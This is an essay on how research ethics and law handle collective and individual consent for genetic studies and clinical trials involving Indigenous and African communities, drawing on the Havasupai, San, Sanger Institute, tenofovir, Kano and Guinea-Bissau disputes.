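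None of the articles on free, prior and informed consent in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples mentions research. Applying the consent requirement to a genetic study means combining those articles with Article 31, which gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their "human and genetic resources". Many people working on research ethics do this. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples* (Cohen, McWhirter and colleagues, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes the declaration as requiring such consent through consultation with Indigenous participants. That is a reasonable aim for research, but the declaration gives the right to peoples rather than to individual participants.

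The OCAP principles of First Nations in Canada (ownership, control, access and possession) grew out of a health survey in the late 1990s. Ownership means a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research, and access means the community can obtain its data wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which lets the community enforce the other three principles. A community that keeps the records on its own server can refuse an AI developer access, but once it has handed over a copy, it has to rely on a contract.

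OCAP may come closer than the international codes to letting a community decide for its members. If a First Nation owns a health dataset, its government could plausibly approve a new use without asking everyone in it again. The principles do not settle what should happen if a member objects. That depends on privacy law and on what members agreed to when they gave the data.

Under the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, Indigenous peoples have collective as well as individual rights to free, prior and informed consent in the collection and use of their data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles to complement the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but which do not address who holds power over the data. The San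 of southern Africa have written their own research code.

In 2002 a committee of the Navajo Nation's council used the Nation's authority to impose a moratorium on all genetic research within its jurisdiction until the Nation had suitable rules for such studies. Genetic research raises particular concerns there. Cohen and colleagues cite work on Native American views of blood as part of identity and group membership, and report that some Navajo people would not accept transfusions from non-Navajo donors. By 2017 Navajo officials were working on a policy that could have ended the moratorium.

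Like any veto, the moratorium can keep willing volunteers out of research but cannot enrol anyone against their will. It is narrower than the Human Genome Diversity Project's protocol because it applies only within the Nation's jurisdiction, so a Navajo student at a distant university could presumably still join a study there. It also disadvantages members because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, scarce data on Indigenous genomes makes it harder to find early signs of disease and limits the usefulness of precision medicine. The Nation judged that its lack of control was worse, and a self-governing people is entitled to make that judgement about research on its own land.

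Cohen and colleagues recommend that researchers who do get a hearing obtain collective consent from local governing organisations before they approach national ethics committees or individuals. The recommendation rests on a single cited paper, but there is a good argument for it. If an ethics committee has already approved a detailed protocol, the community can only accept or reject a finished plan, as critics of the Human Genome Diversity Project complained. The drawback is that individuals hear about the study after their leaders have endorsed it, which makes it more important that they can refuse in private.

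Going to the community first also leaves time to negotiate terms. Cohen and colleagues describe a 1998 model agreement between researchers and an Apache community review board. After deducting 10 percent of any royalties for costs, the university would give the tribe 30 percent of the rest for health and education. Such agreements are uncommon because few laws or research rules provide for community oversight.

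Most of this experience comes from countries where Indigenous peoples have governments or councils that the state recognises to some degree. Of the 186 papers, 117 were about the United States, Australia, New Zealand or Canada alone, and eight were about only Africa or part of it. An African district with an elected council and several ethnic groups may have nobody with the standing of a tribal government, so a developer cannot simply copy the procedure there.

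### Data protection law

Data protection law protects identifiable individuals rather than groups. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, consent expresses the wishes of the "data subject", the living person the data are about. A tribe or council cannot consent on behalf of a competent adult. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. Even for health and genetic data, which get extra protection, EU or national law can allow research without consent if it sets safeguards. As under the Declaration of Taipei, a legislature can allow this but a community cannot.

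Groups have a limited role in enforcement. A person can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and EU member states can let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that national law could allow a German consumer association to sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, without such authorisation. The association still has to argue that someone's rights as a data subject have been infringed.

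The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, which leaves out much of what worries communities about AI. If a company trains a model on anonymous X-rays and the model makes a district look diseased, there may be no data subject on whose behalf to sue. The regulation applies again when a clinic or insurer uses the model on an identifiable person, but any complaint then belongs to that person, not the district. The nearest thing to community consultation is a duty, which can arise before risky processing begins, to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". That wording gives organisations plenty of room not to consult them.

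South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, passed in 2013, protects companies and other legal entities as well as living people, so a registered community association has rights over information about itself. These rights do not extend to its members' medical records, which are information about the members. Consent must still come from the person concerned, or from a competent adult if that person is a child, although there is an exception for research in the public interest. Anyone may complain to the national regulator about misuse of someone's data, including an association that is not itself the victim, but only the data subject, or the regulator at the data subject's request, can sue for damages. Groups can sometimes achieve more by relying on a constitution, as campaigners in Kenya did when they challenged a health data agreement with the United States.

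## Genetic studies that communities disputed

Several of the rules on community approval grew out of disputes over blood and DNA. A genetic study can go wrong when researchers get poor consent from donors, when they bypass whoever speaks for the group, or when somebody later uses the stored samples for a purpose nobody agreed to. The Havasupai tribe's dispute with Arizona State University, the San objections to a 2010 genome paper and the accusations against the Wellcome Sanger Institute involved different problems. In each case the parties agreed on much, but not all, of what happened.

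### Blood from the Havasupai

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people, most of whom live in Supai, a village at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Diabetes had become so common there that many had to leave the canyon for dialysis. In 1989 members of the tribe asked for help from John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with them since 1963. Martin recruited Therese Markow, a geneticist at the university. Scientists had recently linked diabetes among the Pima, another Arizona tribe, to a gene variant that the Havasupai might also carry.

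Drabiak-Syed's *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (2010) reconstructs what followed, mostly from a report by Stephen Hart, a lawyer whom the university hired in 2003 with the tribe's agreement. Martin and Markow proposed classes on nutrition, blood tests for diabetes and a search for genes linked to the disease. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia, but Martin told her the tribe would not be interested. In March 1990 the Tribal Council unanimously approved what its agenda listed as a "diabetes" project, according to *Indian Givers*, a 2004 investigation by the newspaper Phoenix New Times. Less than two months later, a mental health charity awarded Markow $92,880 to study schizophrenia in the Havasupai, and nobody told the council.

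Over 200 people gave blood between 1990 and 1994. In the first year, more than 100 signed a form headed "Medical Genetics at Havasupai", whose stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Daniel Benyshek, a graduate student, took over the collection in 1991. Noticing that people were reluctant to sign, he explained that the research was about diabetes and asked only for spoken consent. Accounts of how many donors he had range from 130 to 200, so his donors probably outnumbered the people who had signed. The university's ethics committee first approved a study of the tribe in January 1991, months after the first samples were taken, and that study was about schizophrenia.

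The search for a diabetes gene failed, but researchers kept the blood in a freezer and continued to use it. Markow sent samples to Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco, and a pharmaceutical company's laboratory, although the form had promised that the research would take place at Arizona State. Researchers based 23 papers, articles and dissertations on the blood, 15 of them about schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration.

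The tribe found out largely by luck in March 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman who had given blood, to hear a doctoral student present his research on the tribe's ancestry. She asked the student whether he had permission to use the blood. He had assumed that Markow had arranged it. Two months later the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

Some of the harm fell on people who had never given a sample. The Havasupai believe that their people began in the canyon, but one of the papers suggested that their ancestors came from Asia. The tribe's vice chairman called this origin in the canyon "the basis of our sovereign rights" in a New York Times report, which the law blog Turtle Talk reproduced as *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). A paper on inbreeding also offended members, who believe that sex between close relatives brings death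 to the family. Donors' lawyers wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the clinic or give blood for their own treatment. The tribe halted all research in Supai, including a new project on diabetes.

### What the Havasupai donors had agreed to

In her defence, Markow told Hart that the signed forms left her free to study any medical or behavioural disorder. She told the New York Times that she had kept the wording simple because English was a second language for many donors and few had finished high school, and that donors could always ask questions. The script for the first donors mentioned schizophrenia and depression alongside diabetes as complicated diseases, but Kevin Zuerlein, the doctor who collected the blood that summer, said he did not read it out word for word. According to a comment from Stanford Law School, *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms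 Better*, the wording would permit the later studies, but a form is only evidence of an agreement, which also depends on what the researchers told people.

Markow's defence covers research on schizophrenia, which is a behavioural disorder on any ordinary reading, but not research on prehistoric migration, which is not a disorder. It also does not cover donors who never signed the form. Markow says that Benyshek collected signed forms and that she lost them when she moved to another university, but Benyshek told Hart that he had never asked for any.

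Writers disagree about whether anyone even used the Havasupai blood samples to study schizophrenia. Ricki Lewis, who wrote a widely used genetics textbook, complained in *HeLa, the Havasupai, and Informed Consent* on PLOS Blogs that hardly anyone had reported Markow's side. In a follow-up article that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted, Lewis concluded that Markow had tested the DNA only for standard, generic markers. Jonathan Marks, the anthropologist who had opposed the Human Genome Diversity Project, disputed this on his blog, Anthropomics (2013), and the Center for Genetics and Society noted in *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* that Lewis did not appear to have spoken to any Havasupai. The best evidence against Lewis's conclusion is Markow's own statement to the New York Times in 2010 that she had examined several genes thought to matter for schizophrenia, among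 other conditions, and had found little to pursue.

Other accusations rest on conflicting accounts. Zuerlein says that Markow asked him to search the clinic's medical records for signs of schizophrenia, which he did alone at night. Markow denies it. Chris Armstrong, her doctoral student, says that she told him to lie to a tribal leader, Rex Tilousi, about the purpose of the research. She denies that too, though Tilousi remembers the conversation as Armstrong does. Armstrong took his allegations to the university in 1997, six years before Carletta Tilousi asked her question, and one of its lawyers dismissed them.

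The courts settled little of the dispute. In 2004 the Havasupai Tribe sued, as did Carletta Tilousi and 51 other members in a separate lawsuit. A federal court dismissed the donors' claim about consent in 2005 because they had agreed to the blood draw and understood what it involved. By this reasoning, their consent would have been valid even if they had been lied to about the purpose of the research. The court sent the claims of negligence and emotional distress back to the state courts. In *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), the Arizona Court of Appeals revived both lawsuits after a lower court had dismissed them, but it ruled only on whether the formal notices of claim contained enough supporting facts.

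In April 2010 the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the university, settled after spending $1.7 million fighting the lawsuits. It paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, about $17,000 each, and returned the 151 remaining samples. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, scholarships and help raising money for a clinic and a high school. The board's president spoke of "the wrong that was done". Markow answered that a decision to avoid costly litigation did not condemn the researchers. Because no court decided whether the later studies exceeded the donors' consent, the case set no legal precedent. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, conclude that the case leaves open what counts as adequate consent for future, possibly unrelated studies.

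### Where the Havasupai safeguards failed

The researchers who worked with the Havasupai had community authorisation, because the council had considered and approved a diabetes project. That is roughly what advocates of a community veto ask for. Individual consent still failed for many donors, because what they heard did not match what the researchers planned. Neither the council nor the donors controlled later use, since people who wanted the samples did not have to go back to them.

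A Canadian case shows that better consent at the start would not have been enough to prevent reuse. Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, compares the Havasupai with the Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia. In 1985 a university researcher collected 833 vials of Nuu-chah-nulth blood to look for a genetic cause of arthritis, and both the leaders and every donor signed consent forms for that study. He took the vials when he moved to Utah and later to Oxford, where other scientists used them to study ancestry and viruses. The Nuu-chah-nulth found out in 2000 and got the blood returned to British Columbia in 2004. They have since set up their own research ethics committee.

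Removing the donors' names would not have solved the problem either, since a study that names the tribe can still stigmatize its members. It could even have made reuse easier because, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains, US regulators exempted samples from the rules on human subjects once researchers had removed the link to identifiable people.

The case also suggests a risk in letting a council decide for its members. In 1997 Martin told a university lawyer that the Tribal Council had been comfortable with research on schizophrenia and alcoholism, but that individual members were not interested. Phoenix New Times could not establish where he got this idea. If he was right, a council with the power to decide for everyone might have approved some of the research that donors later sued over.

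### Four San elders

The San are Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, about 111,000 people who speak at least seven languages. They are of great interest to geneticists because they belong to the oldest known lineage of modern humans. *Complete Khoisan and Bantu genomes from southern Africa* (*Nature*, 2010) reported the full genome of one hunter-gatherer from the Kalahari Desert and the protein-coding parts of three others' genomes, and compared them with the genome of a Bantu man, Archbishop Desmond Tutu.

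The four hunter-gatherers were elderly men in Namibia who could not read, and they gave spoken consent on video. Ethics committees at three universities approved the study and Namibia's health ministry gave permission, but the researchers did not ask any San organisation to approve it. After publication, the Working Group of Indigenous Minorities in Southern Africa (WIMSA), a regional non-governmental organisation, asked how the researchers had obtained consent. San leaders say the researchers refused to give details. WIMSA's deputy director then wrote to *Nature* accusing them of "absolute arrogance, ignorance, and cultural myopia".

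San leaders argued that genetic findings concern a whole people, so the researchers should have sought collective permission in addition to the four men's consent. They doubted that men who could not read had understood a genome study through translators. They also objected to a supplementary document that speculated about San hearing and digestion and suggested that many San women had married Bantu men to escape a feeling of inferiority. They considered "Bushmen" insulting and thought "hunter-gatherer" implied low status. In their view, the ethics committees had also failed by ignoring published guidance on research with Indigenous peoples.

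Vanessa Hayes, the geneticist who obtained the consents, gives a different account in ASBMB's *For vulnerable populations, the thorny ethics of genetic data collection*. She had worked in these communities for more than a decade and had been in contact with WIMSA before the study. She says that when she asked the community whether they wanted WIMSA to represent them, they answered "Hell no". They had decided together, as a family band, and in her view nobody outside the band could decide for them. The researchers also said that the Namibian participants had chosen the disputed names themselves. A later paper by Hayes's team, *Complex Patterns of Genomic Admixture within Southern Africa*, describes the Afrikaans word for Bushmen as the more accepted name locally.

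Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the individual consents were good. In a related study, *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population*, researchers gave the consent text in English, in Afrikaans or through an interpreter. Kabata cites Botes, who thought it unlikely that the men understood what they were agreeing to. An independent interpreter could help answer this question by watching the recordings and reporting on the explanation given, without releasing the recordings to anyone else.

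Whether community authorisation failed depends on which community should have decided. By Hayes's account, the researchers had the agreement of the family band. They did not have the agreement of the San as a whole, but it is unclear who could have given it. Kabata finds the literature on the case inconclusive. She notes that San people are scattered across several countries without recognised self-government, and that Botes found San in South Africa making their own decisions without referring to the San Council there. WIMSA's claim to speak for four men in the Kalahari was therefore weak.

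The complaint about the supplementary document is stronger, and it does not depend on who represents whom. The four men could agree to have their own DNA sequenced, but they could not agree on behalf of San women to a published remark about why those women married. This is close to Juengst's point that a group's permission does nothing to prevent harm from the way scientists describe the group. Showing the draft to San readers before publication would have taken little effort and might well have led the researchers to remove the worst passages.

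The dispute hardly touched on control over later use of the data, perhaps because nobody had much control. Participants in the related studies agreed that researchers would make the data freely available to other scientists. Once the data are open, neither the donors nor a San council can refuse a new study that uses them.

### The San Code of Research Ethics

The dispute helped to produce a code of research ethics. San leaders held a workshop with geneticists, ethicists and lawyers in 2014 and two more workshops in 2016, and the South African San launched the code in Cape Town in March 2017. *The San Code of Research Ethics* includes the text of the code and its history. It is a supporters' account, written by Chennells and Schroeder, a lawyer and an ethicist who have worked with the San for many years.

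The Code calls for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care from researchers, and lists past failures under each heading. The section on respect records that genomics researchers avoided San leaders. Researchers must explain their plans in clear language, disclose their funding and any change of purpose, and discuss possible benefits such as training or paid work as translators. They must also follow an approval process that the San Council manages from the first idea to publication. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the Code, asked researchers to come in through the door and not the window.

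If researchers break the rules, the council can refuse to work with their institution again, and in extreme cases it may publish their names in a "black book". Both penalties matter mainly to researchers who want to return or who care about their reputation among colleagues, so they are probably less of a deterrent to someone who needs only one visit.

The Code also has limited reach. By Chennells and Schroeder's figures, only about 11,000 of the 111,000 San live in South Africa. The four elders lived in Namibia, so the Code would not have covered the study that helped to prompt it, unless the Namibian San had adopted something similar. Where the Code does apply, the council can veto a study even when individuals consent, which could exclude people like the four elders, who by Hayes's account wanted to decide for themselves.

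### The Wellcome Sanger Institute

Stellenbosch University in South Africa and other African institutions had shared DNA samples for research with the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a major genome research centre in England. Some of the samples came from Indigenous groups such as the Nama. In October 2019 The Times of London reported allegations by whistleblowers that the institute had used hundreds of samples to develop a commercial gene chip without the donors' consent. A gene chip tests a person's DNA for many known variants at once.

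Both sides agree that someone at the institute proposed commercial use and that the proposal damaged relations with African partners in 2018. Stellenbosch began an investigation in early 2019. In March, according to TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples*, it served the institute with notice to return the samples and data and to stop any current or planned commercial activity.

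The institute acknowledged the proposal but denied the other allegations. In *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*, it said that it had not pursued the idea, had sold no product based on the research and would receive no money from it. An independent barrister had investigated the complaints in 2018 and found no wrongdoing. The institute then consulted intellectual property lawyers, who concluded that it had not broken any contract or infringed anyone's intellectual property.

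These findings matter, but they do not show whether the samples were used as donors had agreed. A laboratory can keep to its contract with a university and still use samples in ways donors never accepted, if the contract allows more than the consent form. Press reports differ on what donors had accepted. According to *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, in Research Professional News, media reports described permission for non-profit medical research only. TimesLIVE repeated a report that researchers had told donors the samples would be used to study "population history and human evolution". Neither description would cover a chip for sale, but only the consent forms could settle what donors accepted.

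It is also unclear how far the commercial work went. Stellenbosch said it had received a written undertaking that the activities "have been stopped", which suggests that something had started, but the institute said it never pursued the proposal. An undertaking that covers "current or planned" work could fit either account.

Accounts of the samples' return differ. TimesLIVE reported that after seven months Stellenbosch had received neither the DNA nor the data. In a statement of 16 October, the university said that, to the best of its knowledge, all remaining samples had been returned, and that the data transfer was under way. The University of KwaZulu-Natal opened its own investigation.

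If the allegations are true, control over later use failed, because a laboratory far from the donors considered a purpose that their consent did not include. Yet this was the only one of the three cases in which somebody had enough control to object quickly. Stellenbosch had sent the samples under transfer agreements, so it could demand them back within months, whereas the Havasupai had to wait seven years after their discovery. The donors had no such power. After the trouble began, the university contacted their communities, told them what it proposed to do and asked for their support in principle. Community authorisation played no visible part in the decision to share the samples or in the commercial proposal. A standing rule that reviewers must approve commercial use before it starts, as in H3Africa, would probably have caused the argument to happen before anyone lost trust.

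### What the disputes leave out

Case histories show how consent can fail, but not how often it fails or which safeguard prevents most failures. People write about a study when it ends in a lawsuit. *American Indian Genes in the Media* analysed 59 newspaper articles about the Havasupai case, whereas a study that left the council, the donors and the geneticists all content would have produced almost no coverage.

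This can make a useful safeguard look useless. Suppose that geneticists carry out 200 studies in small communities, 150 with the leaders' approval and 50 without. If six studies in each group end in a dispute, half of the disputes will involve studies that had approval. A reader of case histories might conclude that approval makes no difference, even though the risk of a dispute would be 4 percent with approval and 12 percent without it. The Havasupai and Nuu-chah-nulth cases both had approval, but they can't show whether approval helps in general without a count of the studies that caused no dispute.

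The Havasupai learned about the other research because Martin happened to invite Tilousi to a talk, and the Nuu-chah-nulth learned from an article. Other communities may never have found out about similar uses of their blood, so the known cases may leave out some failures.

The record also overrepresents people who speak to lawyers and journalists. Forty-one Havasupai shared in the settlement, out of more than 200 donors, and it is hard to know what the rest thought. The public knows the four San elders' opinions mainly through Hayes, who has a stake in what they thought. Counts of the Havasupai donors also differ. The trade newsletter article *Informed consent process at center of another suit* reports the plaintiffs' count as nearly 400 samples from more than 180 donors, while other sources count over 200 people.

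One of the less contentious studies took place among the ≠Khomani San of South Africa. In 2006, before collecting any DNA, researchers consulted speakers of the community's language, local and traditional leaders, non-profit organisations and a legal counsellor. Each participant then gave spoken consent in front of a second native speaker, and in 2011 the researchers returned to ask those still alive for written consent. *Loss and Gain of Natural Killer Cell Receptor Function*, a paper about immune cells, describes this process in a few sentences of its methods section.

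## Clinical trials that were stopped or contested

Communities usually learn about a disputed genetic study after researchers have taken the blood samples away. A clinical trial is easier to stop, because participants must keep coming back and a health ministry can close the clinic. Since 2004, governments in Cambodia, Cameroon, Ghana and Guinea-Bissau have halted trials after public opposition. Too little community engagement explains some of these closures, but this explanation, though often given, leaves out what the opponents wanted and implies that the trials should have gone ahead.

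### Tenofovir in Cambodia and Cameroon

In the early 2000s, researchers wanted to know whether a daily tablet of the HIV drug tenofovir could also keep healthy people from catching the virus. US government agencies and the Gates Foundation funded trials in several countries. Some participants would take tenofovir and others a placebo, and everyone would get counselling and condoms. Such a trial can show whether the drug prevents infection only if some participants become infected, so the care those people receive is a central part of the trial's terms.

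In Cambodia, researchers planned to recruit 960 sex workers in Phnom Penh for a drug trial. The Women's Network for Unity, a national union of sex workers, opposed testing drugs on poor women and wanted 30 to 40 years of medical insurance against side effects. In July 2004, local representatives and international activists protested at the international AIDS conference in Bangkok. The next month, Prime Minister Hun Sen spoke of human rights and stopped the trial before it had recruited anyone. The health ministry gave no official reason.

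Family Health International, an American non-profit organisation, had enrolled 400 women in Cameroon when the health ministry halted the trial in February 2005. REDS, a Cameroonian group concerned with HIV research ethics, had protested alongside the activists of ACT UP Paris. They said that women who caught HIV would get no care and that participants did not understand the risks, and a French television documentary had carried their allegations.

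The Cameroonian government set up an independent inquiry, which reported that many of the media's allegations about safety were false. It also found that the organisers were not reporting regularly and that their satellite clinic had no formal accreditation, problems that neither the activists nor the journalists had raised. The inquiry recommended that the trial resume once the organisers had fixed both problems, but the site closed permanently.

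### Conflicting accounts of the closures

*Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon* (Mills, Rachlis and colleagues, 2005) counted the reasons cited for the trials' closures in 24 news reports on Cambodia and 13 on Cameroon. The most common reasons in the reports on Cambodia were human rights and the lack of insurance, each cited in 71 percent. The most common in the reports on Cameroon were poor care for women who became infected and poor information about risks, each cited in 69 percent.

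These percentages measure how often journalists repeated a complaint, which may not reflect how accurate it was or how much it influenced ministers. Fourteen of the 24 Cambodian reports named no primary source. Three drew on interviews with trial investigators or officials, and one on interviews with women who might have joined the trial. None of the Cameroonian reports quoted a potential participant.

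The trialists said that activists from rich countries stirred up the opposition and that participants would get better care than they could otherwise expect. One investigator called the Cambodian insurance demand impossibly expensive and said that no trial anywhere covered its participants for life. In Cameroon, though, a representative of Family Health International said that women in the trial would have "life-long access to HIV care and treatment".

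The two promises differ in cost. If 5 percent of the 960 Cambodian women had caught HIV, then over 30 years, insuring all 960 would have meant 28,800 person-years of cover, while treating the 48 infected women would have meant 1,440. An offer to treat only the infected women might not have satisfied the union, but the word "impossible" probably overstated the gap between the two sides.

Ethnographers who interviewed 62 people between 2005 and 2011 reported instead that local organisations had first raised their concerns in letters, emails and requests for meetings. The groups turned to allies abroad only after researchers in Cambodia and Nigeria said they could not address the issues. The ethnographers also found that most participants in a Nigerian trial believed the tablets would protect them from HIV, because the idea of a placebo was unfamiliar to them. That belief may lead women to take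 more risks, so the demand for better explanations was well founded.

The ethnographers had been participant-observers in the Nigerian dispute, so they were not neutral. Their "community" included journalists, scientists and policy makers as well as organisations linked to participants. Still, the ethnographers' account and the trialists' can both be partly right, because a local union can have its own grievance and need foreign help to be heard. The complaints about the trials' terms have held up better than those about safety. Later ethics guidance called for sterile needles in trials with people who inject drugs, and for HIV treatment to be arranged before a trial begins.

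The union had no authority to approve or refuse the trial on behalf of every sex worker in Phnom Penh. Under Weijer and Emanuel's test, researchers had to consult it but did not need its consent. The prime minister made the decision, and the women had little say in it, whether or not they wanted to join.

The closures also left too little data to tell whether tenofovir worked, since the sites in Ghana, Cameroon and Nigeria together recorded only eight new infections. Family Health International had itself closed the Nigerian site because of poor research practice. Activists in Thailand also protested, over the lack of clean needles for participants who injected drugs. The organisers amended the protocol to include access to harm reduction programmes, and the Thai trial continued. In 2013 it showed that tenofovir cut infections by about half.

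### Good Participatory Practice

After the closures, UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, met researchers, funders and activists. In 2007 it published the Good Participatory Practice guidelines with AVAC, an American organisation that campaigns for HIV prevention, and the two revised them in 2011. The guidelines cover a trial from planning to the release of results. Under the guidelines, researchers should find out who has a stake in the trial, set up ways for those people to advise it, and write plans for education, communication and handling controversy. They should also discuss the terms disputed in 2004, including prevention methods, care for people who become infected, and compensation for harm.

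The guidelines give communities a way to be heard early, while researchers can still change a protocol, but they do not give them a veto. The ethnographers complained that researchers could treat engagement as a checklist while keeping control of the design. Cambodian campaigners also produced their own code of practice for research with sex workers, and associations in Cameroon formed a group to review protocols before they reach an ethics committee.

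Family Health International used Good Participatory Practice in FEM-PrEP, a later trial of a daily tablet that combined tenofovir with a second drug. The trial enrolled 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania from 2009. Community outreach staff met local officials and organisations before and during recruitment. The sites also prepared for rumours and bad news, and no government closed the trial.

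FEM-PrEP, a trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV in women, ended early, in 2011, because the pill was making no difference: there were 33 new infections among the women on the drug and 35 among those on the placebo. About 95 percent of participants said they usually or always took the pill, but blood tests found recent use in fewer than 40 percent of the women tested. Many did not think they were at much risk of HIV. Community engagement probably helped the trial run, but the researchers did not learn from it what participants thought of the pill, perhaps because women who valued the clinic's care had reason not to say.

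### Ebola vaccines in Hohoe

In 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, researchers planned vaccine trials in Ghana, including at a site in Hohoe, in the east. Ghana had no Ebola cases, and the researchers wanted healthy volunteers, who would receive a small payment and a mobile phone for follow-up calls. In June, after an outcry in the press and in parliament, the health minister suspended the trials. Parliament approved them five months later, but they never took place. Researchers tested the vaccines in other countries instead.

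In a 2017 BMC Public Health analysis of 139 articles from nine Ghanaian newspapers, 35 percent of the articles criticised the incentives for the Ebola vaccine trials, 33 percent contained the claim that the trials would cause an outbreak, and 21 percent described the trials as secret. Some people feared that scientists would deliberately infect Ghanaians. Others feared that the vaccine itself would cause the disease, and this fear became more common as the debate went on.

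The researchers in Hohoe were accused of secrecy because the story broke before the trials had final approval, and until then the rules barred them from publicising the trials. This restriction was meant to protect the public, but it kept the researchers from responding properly to a rumour about the trials and was part of the reason community engagement was lacking. Critics more often called the payment too small than too large, which makes sense if they saw it as compensation for exposure to Ebola.

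### Whether anyone authorised the Kano trial

In Kano, in northern Nigeria, the dispute is about whether the trial was authorised at all. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, a team from the drug company Pfizer treated 200 children at the city's infectious diseases hospital. Half received trovafloxacin, an antibiotic that no regulator had yet approved, and half received ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children died in the trovafloxacin group and six in the ceftriaxone group. The death counts do not show that trovafloxacin was worse, though critics said Pfizer had made the comparison easier for trovafloxacin by giving too little ceftriaxone.

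Pfizer said nurses had explained the study to parents in the local language and the parents had agreed aloud. Families said nobody had told them that the study was an experiment or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering free standard treatment at the same hospital. Without signed forms or recordings, outsiders can't determine which account is true.

Pfizer's evidence of ethical review was a letter from a Kano hospital's ethics committee, dated March 1996. The hospital had no ethics committee at the time. The Nigerian doctor who led the trial locally told the Washington Post that his office had written the letter about a year after that date and backdated it. In 2001 a Nigerian government panel concluded that Pfizer had run an illegal trial of an unregistered drug, but Pfizer maintained that the government had known of the trial and approved it. Pfizer settled with Kano State in 2009 for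 up to $75 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided the question of consent.

Better engagement would not fix a case like this, because a forged or imaginary approval protects nobody, however well researchers explain the trial. The trial also did lasting damage to trust. When political and religious leaders in Kano stopped polio vaccination in 2003, many people there remembered Pfizer's trial.

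### Hepatitis B vaccine in Guinea-Bissau

The most recent dispute concerns the hepatitis B vaccine, which is already known to work. Mothers often pass the virus, which infects the liver, to their babies at birth, and the World Health Organization recommends a first dose within 24 hours. Guinea-Bissau gives the first dose at six weeks and plans to add one at birth by 2028. Nearly one in five people there have a chronic infection, according to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*.

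The Bandim Health Project, a Danish-led group that has worked in Bissau since 1978, wanted to run a trial before the policy changed, randomising about 14,000 newborns to receive the hepatitis B vaccine at birth or at six weeks. The researchers accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B but wanted to know whether the birth dose also affected deaths, hospital admissions, eczema and children's development. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded $1.6 million for the trial. The Health Secretary at the time, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was a prominent critic of vaccines, and that link caused much of the alarm. The researchers say that they designed the trial and that no funder influenced it.

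The Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B vaccine at birth* defends the trial mainly by arguing that it would withhold nothing, since every child would get at least what the national programme already offers and half would get an extra dose. Keymanthri Moodley, a bioethicist quoted in Medical Brief, answers that children there miss the birth dose because the country can't yet afford to deliver it, not because anyone doubts the vaccine. She compares the trial with the CDC-funded trials of the 1990s in Africa, which gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo.

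*'Suspended or Cancelled'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that about 11 percent of children in Guinea-Bissau have hepatitis B by 18 months. At that rate, about 770 of 7,000 babies who did not receive the birth dose would be infected. The birth dose would not save all of them, and most would catch the virus whether or not the trial took place. The dispute is over whether researchers who have the vaccine available may follow these children without giving it. The WHO thought not, and CIDRAP's *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical* reports two of its further objections, that there was too little evidence of a safety problem to justify the risk and that a design without a placebo risked bias.

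As in Kano, people disagreed about whether the approval was real. The national ethics committee's approval is numbered and dated 5 November 2025. Three weeks later the army took power, and a new health minister, Quinhin Nantote, took office on 29 November. According to Cullinan, Nantote first told a briefing on 22 January 2026 that the committee had not yet met about the trial, and later that it had lacked the technical resources to approve it. Africanews' *US-backed hepatitis B vaccine study halted in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) reports him as saying that the committee's six members never met before the approval. In Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B Birth claim corrections table* (2026), the researchers stood by the approval and explained that Danish committees do not review studies conducted entirely abroad. The trial therefore depended entirely on the approval that Nantote disputed.

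Even a valid ethics approval would not have been enough for the hepatitis B vaccine trial to proceed. According to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, a trial also needs written authorisation from the medicines regulator and explicit clearance from the government (CIDRAP, *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say*). While African officials were saying that the trial was off, a US health official told Scientific American that it would proceed as planned.

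Guinea-Bissau stopped the trial in early 2026, and the University of Southern Denmark, which runs Bandim, then put it on a "full hold". The researchers added a placebo and tests of mothers for hepatitis B and HIV, according to Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026). The national ethics committee approved the revised design on 14 July. A Danish university committee gave a favourable but only advisory opinion on 30 September, and the faculty's dean approved the study on 7 October.

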